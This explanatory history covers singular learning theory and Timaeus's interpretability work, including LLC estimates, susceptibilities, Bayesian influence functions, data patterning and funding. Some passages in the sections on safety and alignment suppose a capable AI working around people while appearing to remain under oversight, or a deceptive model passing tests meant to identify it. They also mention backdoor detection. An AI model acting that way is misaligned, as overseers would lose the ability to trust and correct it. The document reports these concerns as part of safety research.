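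His own explanation has a similar gap. He argued that a network with randomly chosen weights computes a function f with a probability of roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and that training resembles choosing at random among the weights that fit the data. Another commenter pointed out that 2^(−K(f)) is only an upper bound on this probability, up to a constant factor, and that the bound holds for any parameter-function map with a short description, including polynomial fitting. It therefore explains why complicated functions are rare in networks, but not why useful simple functions are so much more probable in networks than in polynomials.

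### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Many critics object that SLT describes Bayesian learners, while engineers train networks with SGD. Skalse did not share this objection because he considered gradient descent "empirically quite similar to Bayesian sampling". Murfet thought the gap between the two was probably bigger than Skalse believed.

The main reason to expect a connection is that SGD is noisy. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights jitter much as they do in the sampler that estimates the LLC. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* says that SGD behaves like a sampler from a flattened posterior if the steps are small, the batches are random and tiny compared with the dataset, and the pattern of the noise changes slowly as the weights move. Under these conditions, higher learning rates and smaller batches flatten the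 distribution. Levine points to another argument, by Khan and Rue, who derive SGD and many other training algorithms as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule.

Such derivations do not show how large the errors are in the landscapes SLT was made for. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) point out that an earlier theoretical link between SGD and Bayesian sampling assumed bowl-shaped minima, which neural networks do not have. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, where the pores are low-loss regions and the LLC describes their shape. In this model, SGD ends up distributed according to a version of the posterior that gives extra weight to the regions SGD can easily reach.

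To test this, they trained a large number of identical small networks on a simple artificial dataset, sorted the solutions into clusters and compared the clusters with approximate samples from the posterior. The SGD solutions fell into one cluster more often than the posterior samples did. After the researchers corrected for accessibility, the two distributions almost matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch) of 0.009. But the correction depends on a length scale, and they chose the value that made their theory fit the SGD results. The model also assumes that training settles into a steady state, and it does not fully cover adaptive algorithms such as Adam.

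Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, proposes a mechanism that doesn't require a Bayesian learner. In the example of the cross, a network on one of the arms has zero loss. Noise keeps knocking the weights off the arm, and the gradient keeps pushing them back. Because the low-loss region widens towards the centre, the weights are on average pulled that way, ten times as strongly at a tenth of the distance. In the limit of small learning rates, the network should reach the centre, the most singular point, and stay there. Larsson extends this picture to all analytic losses and derives a candidate for the limiting motion, in which the weights drift along the zero-loss set towards parts with ever lower λ.

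Larsson's argument is the best theoretical reason so far to expect noisy training to favour singular solutions, but it has gaps. He did not prove that training converges to the motion he describes. The noise in his model is equally strong in all directions, and he studied a fixed dataset with shrinking learning rates, whereas SLT concerns a growing dataset. His result is also relevant to a smaller claim in Skalse's post, that a random walk over crossing valleys spends most of its time away from the crossing if the landscape is not analytic. Skalse allowed that an analytic landscape would be flatter at the crossing and could trap the walk there, as Larsson's calculation suggests. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and makes the loss non-analytic, and Larsson says those networks would need a separate theory.

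The stage experiments count against any close equivalence between SGD and the posterior, because SGD did not always follow the posterior in the toy network or the regression transformers. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper that Hoogland describes as Timaeus's own, concedes that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable parameters, but argues that the theory has still been a useful guide in experiments.

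In practice, researchers often rely on a weaker assumption. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes them as treating the neighbourhood of whatever weights SGD has reached as if it belonged to a Bayesian model. The Bayesian calculation then measures the landscape around those weights but does not predict where SGD will go next. The LLC can still be used as a measurement under this assumption, but the assumption does not explain how training selects one solution over another, which was the question that drew the founders to SLT.

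### Whether it is the right limit

Another objection would apply even if networks were perfect Bayesian learners. Watanabe's formula holds when the number of parameters stays fixed and the number of examples goes to infinity. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025), Dmitry Vaintrob argued that real networks have so many parameters that they may never get near this limit. In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

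He also stressed that exact singularities are fragile. With the loss w₁² + 0.000001·w₂² and both parameters between −1 and 1, the second parameter hardly matters at any tolerance well above one millionth, and the low-loss region shrinks like the strip, as if λ were 1/2. At smaller tolerances the region is an ellipse, so the true λ is 1. Nearly any imperfection in the fit between a network and its task can have this effect. A researcher who measures 1/2 has learned something real about the landscape but has not measured the λ in Watanabe's theorem.

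Vaintrob gave two cases in which he thought SLT's predictions fail. The first is a network that learns modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Methods from physics for systems with very many interacting parts predict its behaviour well, and in their formula each neuron contributes a fixed amount to the free energy. No single singularity controls the total, and the coefficient is not a rational number, although SLT requires it to be. The second case is splitting a large matrix into a product of two smaller ones. Measured weight matrices have a few strong components and a long tail of weaker ones, with no clear gap after which the rest can be treated as zero. According to Vaintrob, a singular approximation then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, though he left out much of the mathematics.

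He thought Timaeus's measurements were valuable and wanted people to describe them in the language of thermodynamics, without assuming that a singularity explains them. Murfet had told Skalse in 2023 that only experiments can settle whether an infinite-data formula is useful at realistic sizes. The formula's success in the toy network was encouraging, but that network was tiny.

Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, raised a related doubt in a 2024 comment on Timaeus's funding proposal *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. He wrote that he had seen "theoretically nice approximations like neural tangent kernel" turn out to explain little, so he would need more evidence than usual before accepting SLT. The neural tangent kernel describes networks with infinitely wide layers. Each weight in such a network barely moves during training, and the network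 behaves like a linear model that theorists can solve exactly. But it never learns new internal features, which is a large part of what real networks do.

Theorists later agreed that this had been the wrong limit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes how they found another infinite-width limit in which networks do learn features. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) notes that networks in the older limit cannot match those that learn features. SLT does not have this defect, because it deals with finite-width networks whose weights can move anywhere. It could still have the broader defect that Vaintrob identified, which is that the theory is exact in a limit that real networks do not approach.

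Gleave said he had not evaluated Timaeus's research in depth. He disclosed that he advised the organisation informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's offices. He praised the team and expected it to change direction if SLT proved unproductive.

### A test against a known circuit

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues, three computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the first comparison between SLT's geometry and an independently identified mechanism in a pretrained language model, Pythia-1B. They chose a task with a known algorithm, closing nested brackets such as ( [ ] ). A program can solve it by keeping a stack of the brackets still open, so the researchers knew what a correct solution must track at every position. Pythia-1B is only fairly good at this task. With four types of bracket, it ranked the correct closing bracket first 59.5 per cent of the time,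 and most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal.

The researchers found the circuit by intervening on the model, without looking at the geometry. They set the output of each of the 144 components to zero, restored components until most of the ability came back, and traced what each one passed on. This gave 26 components in five stages, which encode the bracket, update the model's record of the stack, read off the type needed, convert that into a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. As a check, the researchers removed the stack information from the components that write it, and accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing random information of the same size left accuracy at about 60 per cent.

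Measuring the geometry was harder. When Ji and colleagues ran the usual sampler with the standard settings of Timaeus's devinterp package, the weights moved several times their typical size. None of the 48 chains stayed in the region where the model's predictions were roughly intact, and most of the LLC estimates were negative. A spring stiff enough to hold the weights in place overwhelmed the influence of the loss. The earlier Pythia estimates by Urdshals and colleagues used a stiffer spring and adaptive steps, so this failure does not necessarily apply to them, but it is a serious warning about the default settings. Ji and colleagues instead fixed in advance how far the predictions could change, sampled only small displacements, and separately calculated the curvature of the loss for every component at every checkpoint.

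They then used rank correlations to compare these measurements with each component's causal effect, meaning how much the model's predictions changed when they removed it. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Geometric measure | Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LLC estimate, final checkpoint, artificial brackets | Causal effect, all 144 components | 0.64 |
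| LLC estimate, final checkpoint, brackets in natural text | Causal effect, all 144 components | 0.16 |
| Change in total curvature between checkpoints | Change in causal effect, all 144 components | 0.51 |
| Change in number of constrained directions | Change in causal effect, 118 components outside the circuit | 0.47 |
| Change in number of constrained directions | Change in causal effect, 26 circuit components | 0.09 |

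The figures for changes are medians, adjusted for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the stage of training. Curvature and causal effect were positively associated for 97 per cent of components, and the association held on new inputs. So the geometry does follow the mechanism to some extent.

However, much of the agreement comes from a trend across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's curvature with the typical change in causal effect across the model, the correlation was 0.50, almost the same as when they used the component's own change. Total curvature is therefore better for detecting when the model changes than for identifying which component changed.

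The 0.64 also depends little on anything distinctive to SLT. At the settings the researchers used, the LLC estimate ranked the components almost exactly as plain curvature did, with a correlation of 0.997. The count of constrained directions, which is closer to the real λ, failed for the components that mattered most. Ji and colleagues explain this with a model whose output is s times a single parameter. The data fix that parameter, so λ is 1/2 for any s, but removing the parameter does far more damage when s is large. A circuit component can likewise grow more important without any new constraint on its weights, and so without changing λ. The count also never levelled off as the researchers made the measurement finer, because the curvatures had no gap between large and small. Vaintrob had expected that LLC estimates in realistic networks would not level off either.

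The measure also failed when parts of the network were redundant. The eight attention heads in the first layer back each other up, so removing all of them does far more harm than would be expected from removing each one separately. Changes in the heads' summed curvature correlated with the sum of their individual effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). A safety researcher who relied on this measure could underestimate a capability spread over several components.

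The fall from 0.64 to 0.16 on natural text is harder to interpret, because that test had only 177 closing brackets, against 5,493 in the artificial one, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text. The result also depends on the units of displacement. When the researchers used displacements of the same absolute size for all weights, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. The exact λ would be the same in any units, so this is another sign that the estimates measure something other than the exact λ. The study covers only one model and one task.

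### Truth, prediction and safety

Much of the argument about SLT mixes up three questions. One is whether the theorems are true, which neither Skalse nor Vaintrob doubted. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested in response to Skalse that a table comparing "what we want" with "what SLT currently says" would have avoided much of the confusion.

The theorems had some success in predicting the behaviour of the toy network and the regression transformers, but they have not predicted which solutions SGD will reach or when a component will become important. In 2023 Murfet described SLT as "not yet a theory of deep learning", and the evidence since then has not changed that.

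Success at prediction would not guarantee safety. Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss, and SLT's theorems do not settle whether its own tools can. In its 2024 proposal, Timaeus planned to use data-refined LLCs to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Hoogland reported in August 2026 that Timaeus had not built the detector. A tool can also be useful even if the theory behind it is wrong about why it works. If Vaintrob is right, Timaeus's measurements could help safety researchers even in networks where Watanabe's limit never applies, but researchers would have to use experiments, not the theorems, to show that the measurements are reliable.

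## Reading and steering networks through their data, 2025 and 2026

Refined LLCs could show when a particular attention head was changing, but not which parts of the training data caused the change. In 2025 this became one of Timaeus's main questions. It matters in practice because developers decide what a network trains on but can't write circuits into it by hand.

### The case for studying data

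In the February 2025 position paper *You Are What You Eat*, Timaeus and its collaborators argued that patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, which guides how training builds an algorithm inside the network. In their account, this algorithm then determines how the network behaves in situations the training data did not cover.

Most alignment methods act only on the beginning of this chain, by adjusting the training data. The paper compares this to industrial chemistry, in which engineers control the ingredients and the conditions. But unlike chemists, AI developers do not know in advance what they will get.

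An obvious remedy is better data. If two algorithms fit the existing examples equally well, developers can add examples that separate them. The researchers argued that this may not be enough, even if the intended behaviour is the single best solution. Such behaviour may involve many rules and exceptions, while a shortcut with a much lower λ handles nearly all the examples. According to the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner prefers the shortcut as long as

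n / log n < (λ of intended solution − λ of shortcut) / (loss of shortcut − loss of intended solution)

Suppose the shortcut fails on one example in a thousand and its loss there is higher by 1, so its average loss is higher by 0.001. If its λ is lower by 50, the learner keeps the shortcut until there are about 670,000 examples. The shortcut lasts longer if it fails less often. With one failure in ten thousand examples, the switch comes at about 8 million.

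The formula does not show that the intended behaviour will be the more complex one. In the ridge regression experiment, which the paper cites as a sign that SGD can behave this way, the simpler solution was the one that worked on new tasks. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or hurt. The researchers gave reasons to think human values are complex, but no measurements.

They also worried that real data contains deep patterns that nobody wants an AI system to act on. For example, acquiring resources is useful for almost any goal. A very capable system might also learn that people make comparatively poor decisions, and begin to work around them while appearing to remain under human oversight.

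One objection is that alignment can advance by trial and error, as machine learning has. The researchers replied with the history of the steam engine, which Hoogland also told in a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Engineers improved the engines by tinkering, but accidents multiplied as pressures and temperatures became extreme, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. This history is a reason to want some theory of deep learning, but not to expect SLT to be the right one. Another objection is that nobody will ever understand large networks well enough. The researchers pointed to recent successes in interpretability but conceded that it may be impossible to understand networks as well as safety requires.

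They proposed two research directions: "learning to read" the structure in a network and "learning to write" it by choosing the data. Timaeus published work on the first within two months.

### Measuring how a component responds to data

In physics, a material's magnetic susceptibility measures how much its magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to neural networks in *Structural Inference*. They measured how much a small change in the data affects how tightly the data constrain one component of the network.

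To define a susceptibility, they chose a component C, such as an attention head, and a kind of data to probe it with, such as computer code. If q is the original data distribution and q′ the probe, a slightly shifted distribution is

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

Here h is the share of the probe data in the mixture. Next they needed a quantity to observe. They used φ_C, the rise in loss when only the weights of C move and the rest of the network stays fixed. Its average over samples near the trained weights is, up to a constant factor, the weight-refined LLC estimate. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which this average changes as h increases from zero:

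χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ_C⟩/dh = −Cov(φ_C, L′ − L)

The angle brackets denote the average, L′ is the loss on the probe data, L is the loss on the original data, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together.

The second half of the formula makes the method practical because it avoids retraining the network or sampling from a new posterior. A small shift h multiplies the posterior weight of each setting by about 1 − nβh(L′ − L), which moves weight from settings that do relatively badly on the probe data to those that do relatively well. If φ_C tends to be high at the settings that lose weight, its average falls by nβh times the covariance, which can be estimated using samples from the original posterior.

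The probe can be as small as one token in one context, in which case L′ is the loss on that token alone. Baker and colleagues subtracted each head's average to make the sign of the result meaningful. A negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, because changes to the head that make the token less likely also tend to make the model worse overall. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses the token, perhaps by favouring another one.

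### Finding the induction circuit in a table

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the two-layer language model from the stage experiments, which has 16 attention heads and about 3 million parameters. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen kinds of text, including patents, legal opinions, emails and code. For each layer, they made a table of susceptibilities with a row for every token and a column for every head.

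To look for groups, they used principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of columns that account for most of the variation in a table. The three main components of each layer matched patterns in text that people can recognise:

| Component | Share of variation, first layer | Share of variation, second layer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Where words begin and end |
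| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction patterns against word endings |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, less clearly |

The most important result was the second component, which separated all five heads that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit from all the other heads. The same split appeared in all four training runs that the researchers examined. The third component's five positive heads included the three that earlier experiments had linked to bracket matching, but the role of at least one of the other two was unclear.

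The first component accounts for nearly all the variation in the table, so the induction circuit accounts for only a small part. The researchers also knew what to look for, since earlier work had mapped this model thoroughly. Still, the calculation separated the heads correctly without any information about which ones belonged together.

Several checks suggest that the susceptibilities are more than noise. In theory, the susceptibility to a whole dataset should be proportional to the average susceptibility over its tokens, with a slope of 10 at the settings the researchers used. They measured a slope of 9.79, with a correlation of 0.958. They also found that a head can respond in opposite ways to the same token. In scientific papers, one head had positive susceptibilities for "to" as an English word and negative ones for "to" as part of a mathematical typesetting command.

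The simpler baseline was ablation, the usual test of disabling a head and measuring the change in loss. In the examples examined, susceptibilities had a negligible correlation with ablation results. In one legal text, repeated sequences stood out clearly in a head's susceptibilities but not in its ablation results. Susceptibilities therefore contain different information from ablation, though not necessarily better information. Ablation tests a causal effect directly, whereas a susceptibility describes what happens under small random changes to the weights.

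The estimates also share the sampler's weaknesses. Baker and colleagues used the same temperature and spring stiffness as the compression study and wrote that the effect of these settings on susceptibilities was poorly understood.

Cost is less of an obstacle. Baker and colleagues ran the measurements on all 384 attention heads of two Pythia models, at about $2,000 per checkpoint for the model with 410 million parameters and $5,000 for the one with 1.4 billion. They did not expect principal component analysis to be enough to interpret the results in larger models.

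### Hundreds of clusters in a larger model

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied a more elaborate analysis to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. Spectroscopists shine light on a material and infer its structure from the frequencies at which it responds strongly. The paper used 780,000 tokens in context in place of light, 60,000 from each of 13 kinds of text.

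The researchers connected each token to those with the most similar lists of susceptibilities, forming a large network. They searched it for groups with low conductance, meaning that few of a group's connections lead out of it. A search from a random starting point usually ended in the dense middle of the network, so they repeatedly removed the points they had found and searched again. This produced 510 clusters.

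Some clusters separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk that multiplies two numbers is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, and an opening bracket after the name of a function is in a different cluster from one before a multiple-choice option. Others group different tokens. The letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign, and "will", "must", "should" and "would" share one when they follow a subject. There are also clusters for months and seasons and for the successive parts of an HTML tag.

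A language model wrote the cluster descriptions, and people reviewed them. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the tokens.

Gordon and colleagues explained the clusters with a mathematical idea from earlier work by Chen and Murfet. One can treat the probabilities of each next token in each context as an enormous table and break it down into basic patterns, or modes. A token's susceptibility is then a weighted sum of the model's responses to these modes:

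χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − χ̄

Here x is the context and y the next token. The weight s_αβ(xy) depends only on the data and describes how much a pair of modes, α and β, accounts for y following x. The response χ_αβ depends on the model, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average zero. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so they should be close together. If the model has not learned to tell two patterns apart, their tokens should also be close together. Nobody can compute the modes of real language, however, so the researchers could not directly check this possible explanation of the clusters.

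They compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a widely used interpretability method that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) had a matching feature. The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M. Several SAE features can also be active on one token, while each token belongs to at most one cluster. The researchers warned against reading too much into the figure for both reasons. The overlap suggests that the two methods pick up some of the same structure. It is less clear whether susceptibilities add anything to SAEs, or how much of the clustering could be reproduced from neighbouring words alone.

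The clusters partly persisted in larger models. When Gordon and colleagues measured the same groups of tokens using susceptibilities from models of 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the groups remained much better separated than random ones. But when they searched for clusters in the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358. Larger models presumably distinguish more patterns, so the method was probably missing some. The researchers suggested that sampling becomes harder and distances noisier as models grow, and they acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated the method at frontier scale.

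### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Susceptibilities link data to parts of a network. Influence functions link one example to another. Statisticians have used them since the 1970s to estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. The classical formula is

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i, φ is the quantity of interest (often the loss on another example), ∇ denotes a gradient, and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has a billion rows and a billion columns. In a singular model it also has no inverse.

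Engineers usually work with approximations. One of the best is EK-FAC, which breaks the Hessian into smaller blocks, one for each layer, and simplifies them further. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoided the Hessian altogether. They ran the same sampler that estimates the LLC, recorded the loss on every example at each step, and calculated

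Bayesian influence = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together as the weights move, training on one should help with the other.

A case with one weight shows how the formulas are related. Suppose the total loss has curvature H, and the two losses have slopes a and b. The classical influence is −ab/H. Posterior samples of the weight have variance 1/H, so the covariance of the losses is ab/H and the two formulas agree. If H is zero, the classical formula divides by zero. The Bayesian version gives −ab/γ, because the spring, with stiffness γ, keeps the variance at 1/γ, but this answer depends on the researcher's choice of γ. Engineers who use the classical formula add a similar constant to the Hessian and face the same problem.

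Kreer and colleagues tested their Bayesian method against rivals more thoroughly than Timaeus's other data methods had been tested. They trained ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, many times on random subsets of its data, and checked how well each method's scores predicted the resulting losses. The Bayesian method performed about as well as EK-FAC. It was slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on larger ones, where the difference was within the margin of error. EK-FAC was about five times faster. Both consistently beat TRAK and GradSim.

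The results for language were weaker. When the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-14M, EK-FAC predicted the outcome of retraining better than their own method did. They attributed this to the difficulty of sampling in language models. That explanation is worrying because Timaeus most wants to use the method on language models.

On Pythia-2.8B the method at least matched individual tokens sensibly, such as "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three". It can compute influences between all pairs of tokens in a set of texts at once, while EK-FAC would need a separate pass for every token.

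In a test with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models the researchers compared, and used the same amount of memory. EK-FAC spends much of its time on preparation done once for each model, so it becomes more competitive as the number of queries grows. Retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute, so nobody checked whether the Bayesian method's answers were accurate for them. Kreer and colleagues call their results state of the art, which is fair for a small image classifier but not for language models. They did not test the method on a frontier model.

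### Influence that changes during training

Classical influence functions give each pair of examples a single value, calculated at the end of training. If networks learn in stages, that value may hide large changes in influence between stages. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, published in October 2025, instead tracked Bayesian influence throughout training.

The researchers began with a posterior that is partway through a transition between two phases, U and V, with probabilities π_U and π_V. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j then has two parts. One is the average of the covariances within each phase. The other comes from the difference between the phases:

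π_U · π_V · (average loss on i in U − in V) · (average loss on j in U − in V)

If the phases differ by 0.2 in their loss on i and by 0.3 in their loss on j, and each phase has half the probability, this term is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.015. When the split is 95 to 5, the term is about 0.003. Influence can therefore peak at a transition, and it should peak most sharply for the examples whose loss differs most between the two phases. It can also change sign, so an example that is helpful in one phase can be harmful in another.

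The researchers tested this on a deep linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. It learns broad distinctions first, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. As they expected, training on the dog helped with the sparrow while the network was learning what animals have in common. Later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, training on the dog made the sparrow harder to learn. Influence peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction.

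The researchers confirmed the pattern by retraining the network without the dog. The dog's effect on the other examples rose and fell in a similar way. They also removed examples for only short periods, and the effect was largest when the removal coincided with the peak in Bayesian influence. This is useful to anyone who wants to change what a network learns, because it suggests that the timing of data matters as well as its content.

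The experiment is stronger evidence that influence changes over time than that SLT explains the change. The network is simple enough that the researchers could calculate its influences exactly, and the classical formula with a constant added to the Hessian gave a similar pattern. The theory also describes a posterior spread over two phases, while the sampler stays close to a single checkpoint and may never reach the other phase.

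The researchers reported similar effects in language models. The influence of tokens with a structural role, such as delimiters and repeated sequences, changed suddenly around known developmental stages.

### Patterning: choosing data to produce a structure

Susceptibilities predict how a network's structure responds to a change in the data. In January 2026, Wang and Murfet reversed the calculation, choosing the response they wanted and working out which change in the data should produce it. They called this patterning.

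They described the network's structure with a list of measurements, μ, such as the average of φ_C for every attention head. For small changes, the two directions of the calculation are

dμ = χ · dh

dh = χ† · dμ_target

where dh is a list of changes in the weight of each kind of data, χ is the table of susceptibilities, and χ† is its pseudo-inverse. Many different changes in the data could produce the same response, and the pseudo-inverse selects the smallest. Suppose one measurement rises by 2 for each unit of extra weight on code and by 1 for each unit on legal text. To raise it by 1, the formula adds 0.4 units of code and 0.2 of legal text, since 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1. Some targets are impossible because no available change in the data affects them.

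The calculation gives the response of the posterior, not of SGD, so Wang and Murfet had to train new networks to test whether it works in practice.

#### Strengthening and suppressing the induction circuit

Their first experiment again used the 3-million-parameter language model. The target was the second principal component, which separates the induction circuit from the other heads. For such a target, the formula reduces to reweighting each training token according to its value on that component.

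Wang and Murfet multiplied the training loss on tokens strongly associated with induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models at each setting for about 20,000 steps. With a multiplier of 0, the induction circuit almost entirely failed to form. With 2 or 4, it formed earlier and became stronger. The unmodified models, with a multiplier of 1, usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

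The interventions had side effects. The models with a multiplier of 1 reached the lowest loss on the original data, and those with 0 reached the highest, as one would expect if the latter could not use a common pattern. Suppressing induction also altered the model's responses to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets, though its responses to most other patterns stayed fairly stable.

The models with a multiplier of 1 were a proper control, but Wang and Murfet did not compare patterning with another way of selecting data. A simple alternative would be to use a short program to find pairs of tokens that have already appeared together in the text, and then change their weight directly. Unsurprisingly, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences fails to form when such sequences have little weight in training. It is more interesting that the susceptibilities identified the right tokens,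 but the experiment does not show whether they did so better than the short program would.

They certainly took more compute. Training the model takes the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes, each processing one sample. Computing the susceptibilities for this experiment took 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many. Wang and Murfet expected the ratio to improve for larger models, because the compute needed for training grows faster with size than the compute needed to measure a fixed number of components. They also suggested training a second model to predict susceptibilities.

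In two further experiments, the researchers edited the training data by hand. In a map of the original model's susceptibilities, long runs of spaces form a shape they call a fin. After they shortened these runs in the training data, the fin lost its coherent form. After they added long runs of closing curly brackets, these formed a new fin. The results confirm that changes in data show up in the susceptibilities, but the researchers did not use the susceptibility formula to choose the changes.

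#### Choosing between two algorithms

The other main experiment is closer to the problem in the position paper, because two different algorithms fit the training data perfectly. Small transformers learned to decide whether strings of up to 40 brackets are correctly nested. A network could check the nesting, or it could count the brackets and accept any string with as many opening as closing ones. The two rules give different answers for "))((", which has equal counts but is wrongly nested. The training data contained no strings like this, so either rule would classify all of it correctly.

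Other researchers had found that some networks learned to count and others learned to check nesting, depending on their design and random starting weights. Both rules have zero training loss, so a network should learn the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet aimed to change which rule had the lower λ.

They took the three networks that most clearly checked nesting and the three that most clearly counted, and measured how each of 1,024 training strings affected the LLC of each group. According to the formula, the strings to add are those that raise the LLC of the unwanted solution more than that of the wanted one. Two types stood out: "almost nested" strings, which would be correct without two extra closing brackets at the end, and "almost equal" strings, which have two more brackets of one kind than of the other and in which the running count of closing brackets exceeds that of opening brackets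 for much of the string.

The researchers generated thousands of new strings of each type and used them to replace some of the incorrect strings in the training data. Both rules still classified every training string correctly. The researchers trained 100 networks on each version of the data and tested them on strings like "))((". Scores on this test are close to 1 for networks that check nesting and close to 0 for networks that count parentheses.

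| Training data | Change in LLC | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Rose for networks that check nesting, hardly changed for those that count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Fell, mostly for networks that check nesting | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. The LLCs had changed as the theory predicted, so this is the best evidence for patterning so far. With more "almost equal" strings, the networks moved towards nesting, but less decisively. The theory predicted that the strings would do this by making counting more complex, but they made nesting simpler instead. Wang and Murfet suggested that the change in the data may have been too large for a formula that assumes very small changes.

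The result can also be explained without the LLC. In an "almost nested" string, the nesting goes wrong only at the end, but a network that counts can reject the string from the totals. In an "almost equal" string, the totals are close but the nesting is wrong in many places. Each type is easier to reject with one rule than with the other, and training might favour the easier rule whether or not free energy is involved. Someone who understood both rules could have designed similar strings by hand. The experiment did not test strings chosen by a person for comparison, so it does not show how much the susceptibilities contributed.

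#### From brackets to alignment

Wang and Murfet hope to use patterning to make undesirable solutions more complex, so that training avoids them. For example, a developer might require that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data. Deleting deceptive text might not be enough, because one pattern can be spread over many examples that look unrelated. They write that the link between their measurements and safety needs further study.

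The bracket experiment also relied on having networks that already used the unwanted solution. Wang and Murfet could identify these networks with a simple test and measure the solution in them. A developer who fears that a model will learn to deceive may have no deceptive model to measure, and a deceptive model might pass a test meant to identify it.

Other researchers have changed the behaviour of much larger models by simpler means. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding more documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data of language models reduced a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, more than 2,000 times as many as the model in the induction experiment. The effect weakened after further training but did not disappear. The method selects documents by subject and does not require calculating susceptibilities. It does not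 reveal which structures changed inside the models, whereas patterning is meant to control those structures. Even so, patterning would have to outperform this kind of baseline before a frontier developer had a reason to use it.

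## Money, staff and partners, 2023 to 2026

Timaeus relied on grants. Its recorded grants before the merger total about $5 million, not including support from the UK AI Security Institute, the amount of which Timaeus did not state in its reports.

### From a six-month project to millions of dollars

Timaeus received its first money in August 2023 through Manifund's regranting programme, which collects donations and lets chosen experts decide who gets them. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) reports that four of these experts gave a total of $143,200. The main funder was Evan Hubinger, Hoogland's former mentor, and the others were Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd.

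Other published figures differ slightly. At its launch, Timaeus put the grant at $142,000, and in 2025 it put its initial budget at $145,000. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) gives a total for 2023 that implies another $1,100 from elsewhere. The remaining differences look like rounding.

Timaeus had no charity of its own at first, so it used Ashgro as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that accepts grants on a project's behalf and handles the administration. By 2025, grants went directly to a new charity, Timaeus Research Inc.

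The next large grant came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF (2023) lists $426,000 for Timaeus in the second half of 2023, plus $29,400 from Tallinn through a parallel programme, Lightspeed Grants. Manifund rounds the total to $455,000 and Richardson to $500,000. The same list includes $20,000 for the organisers of the SLT summit and $50,900 for "Carroll Developmental Interpretability", presumably Liam Carroll's work. Tallinn supported Timaeus again in the next two rounds, as SFF (2024) and SFF (2025) show.

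Timaeus gained a larger funder, the foundation Good Ventures, in January 2025. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants totalling $1,557,000, made on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker later renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy lists the same amount.

| Date | Source of the money | Amount | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Manifund regrantors | $143,200 | For the six-month test |
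| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn, through SFF and Lightspeed | $455,400 | General support |
| By mid-2024 | Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | About $200,000 | Estimated by subtraction from Timaeus's total |
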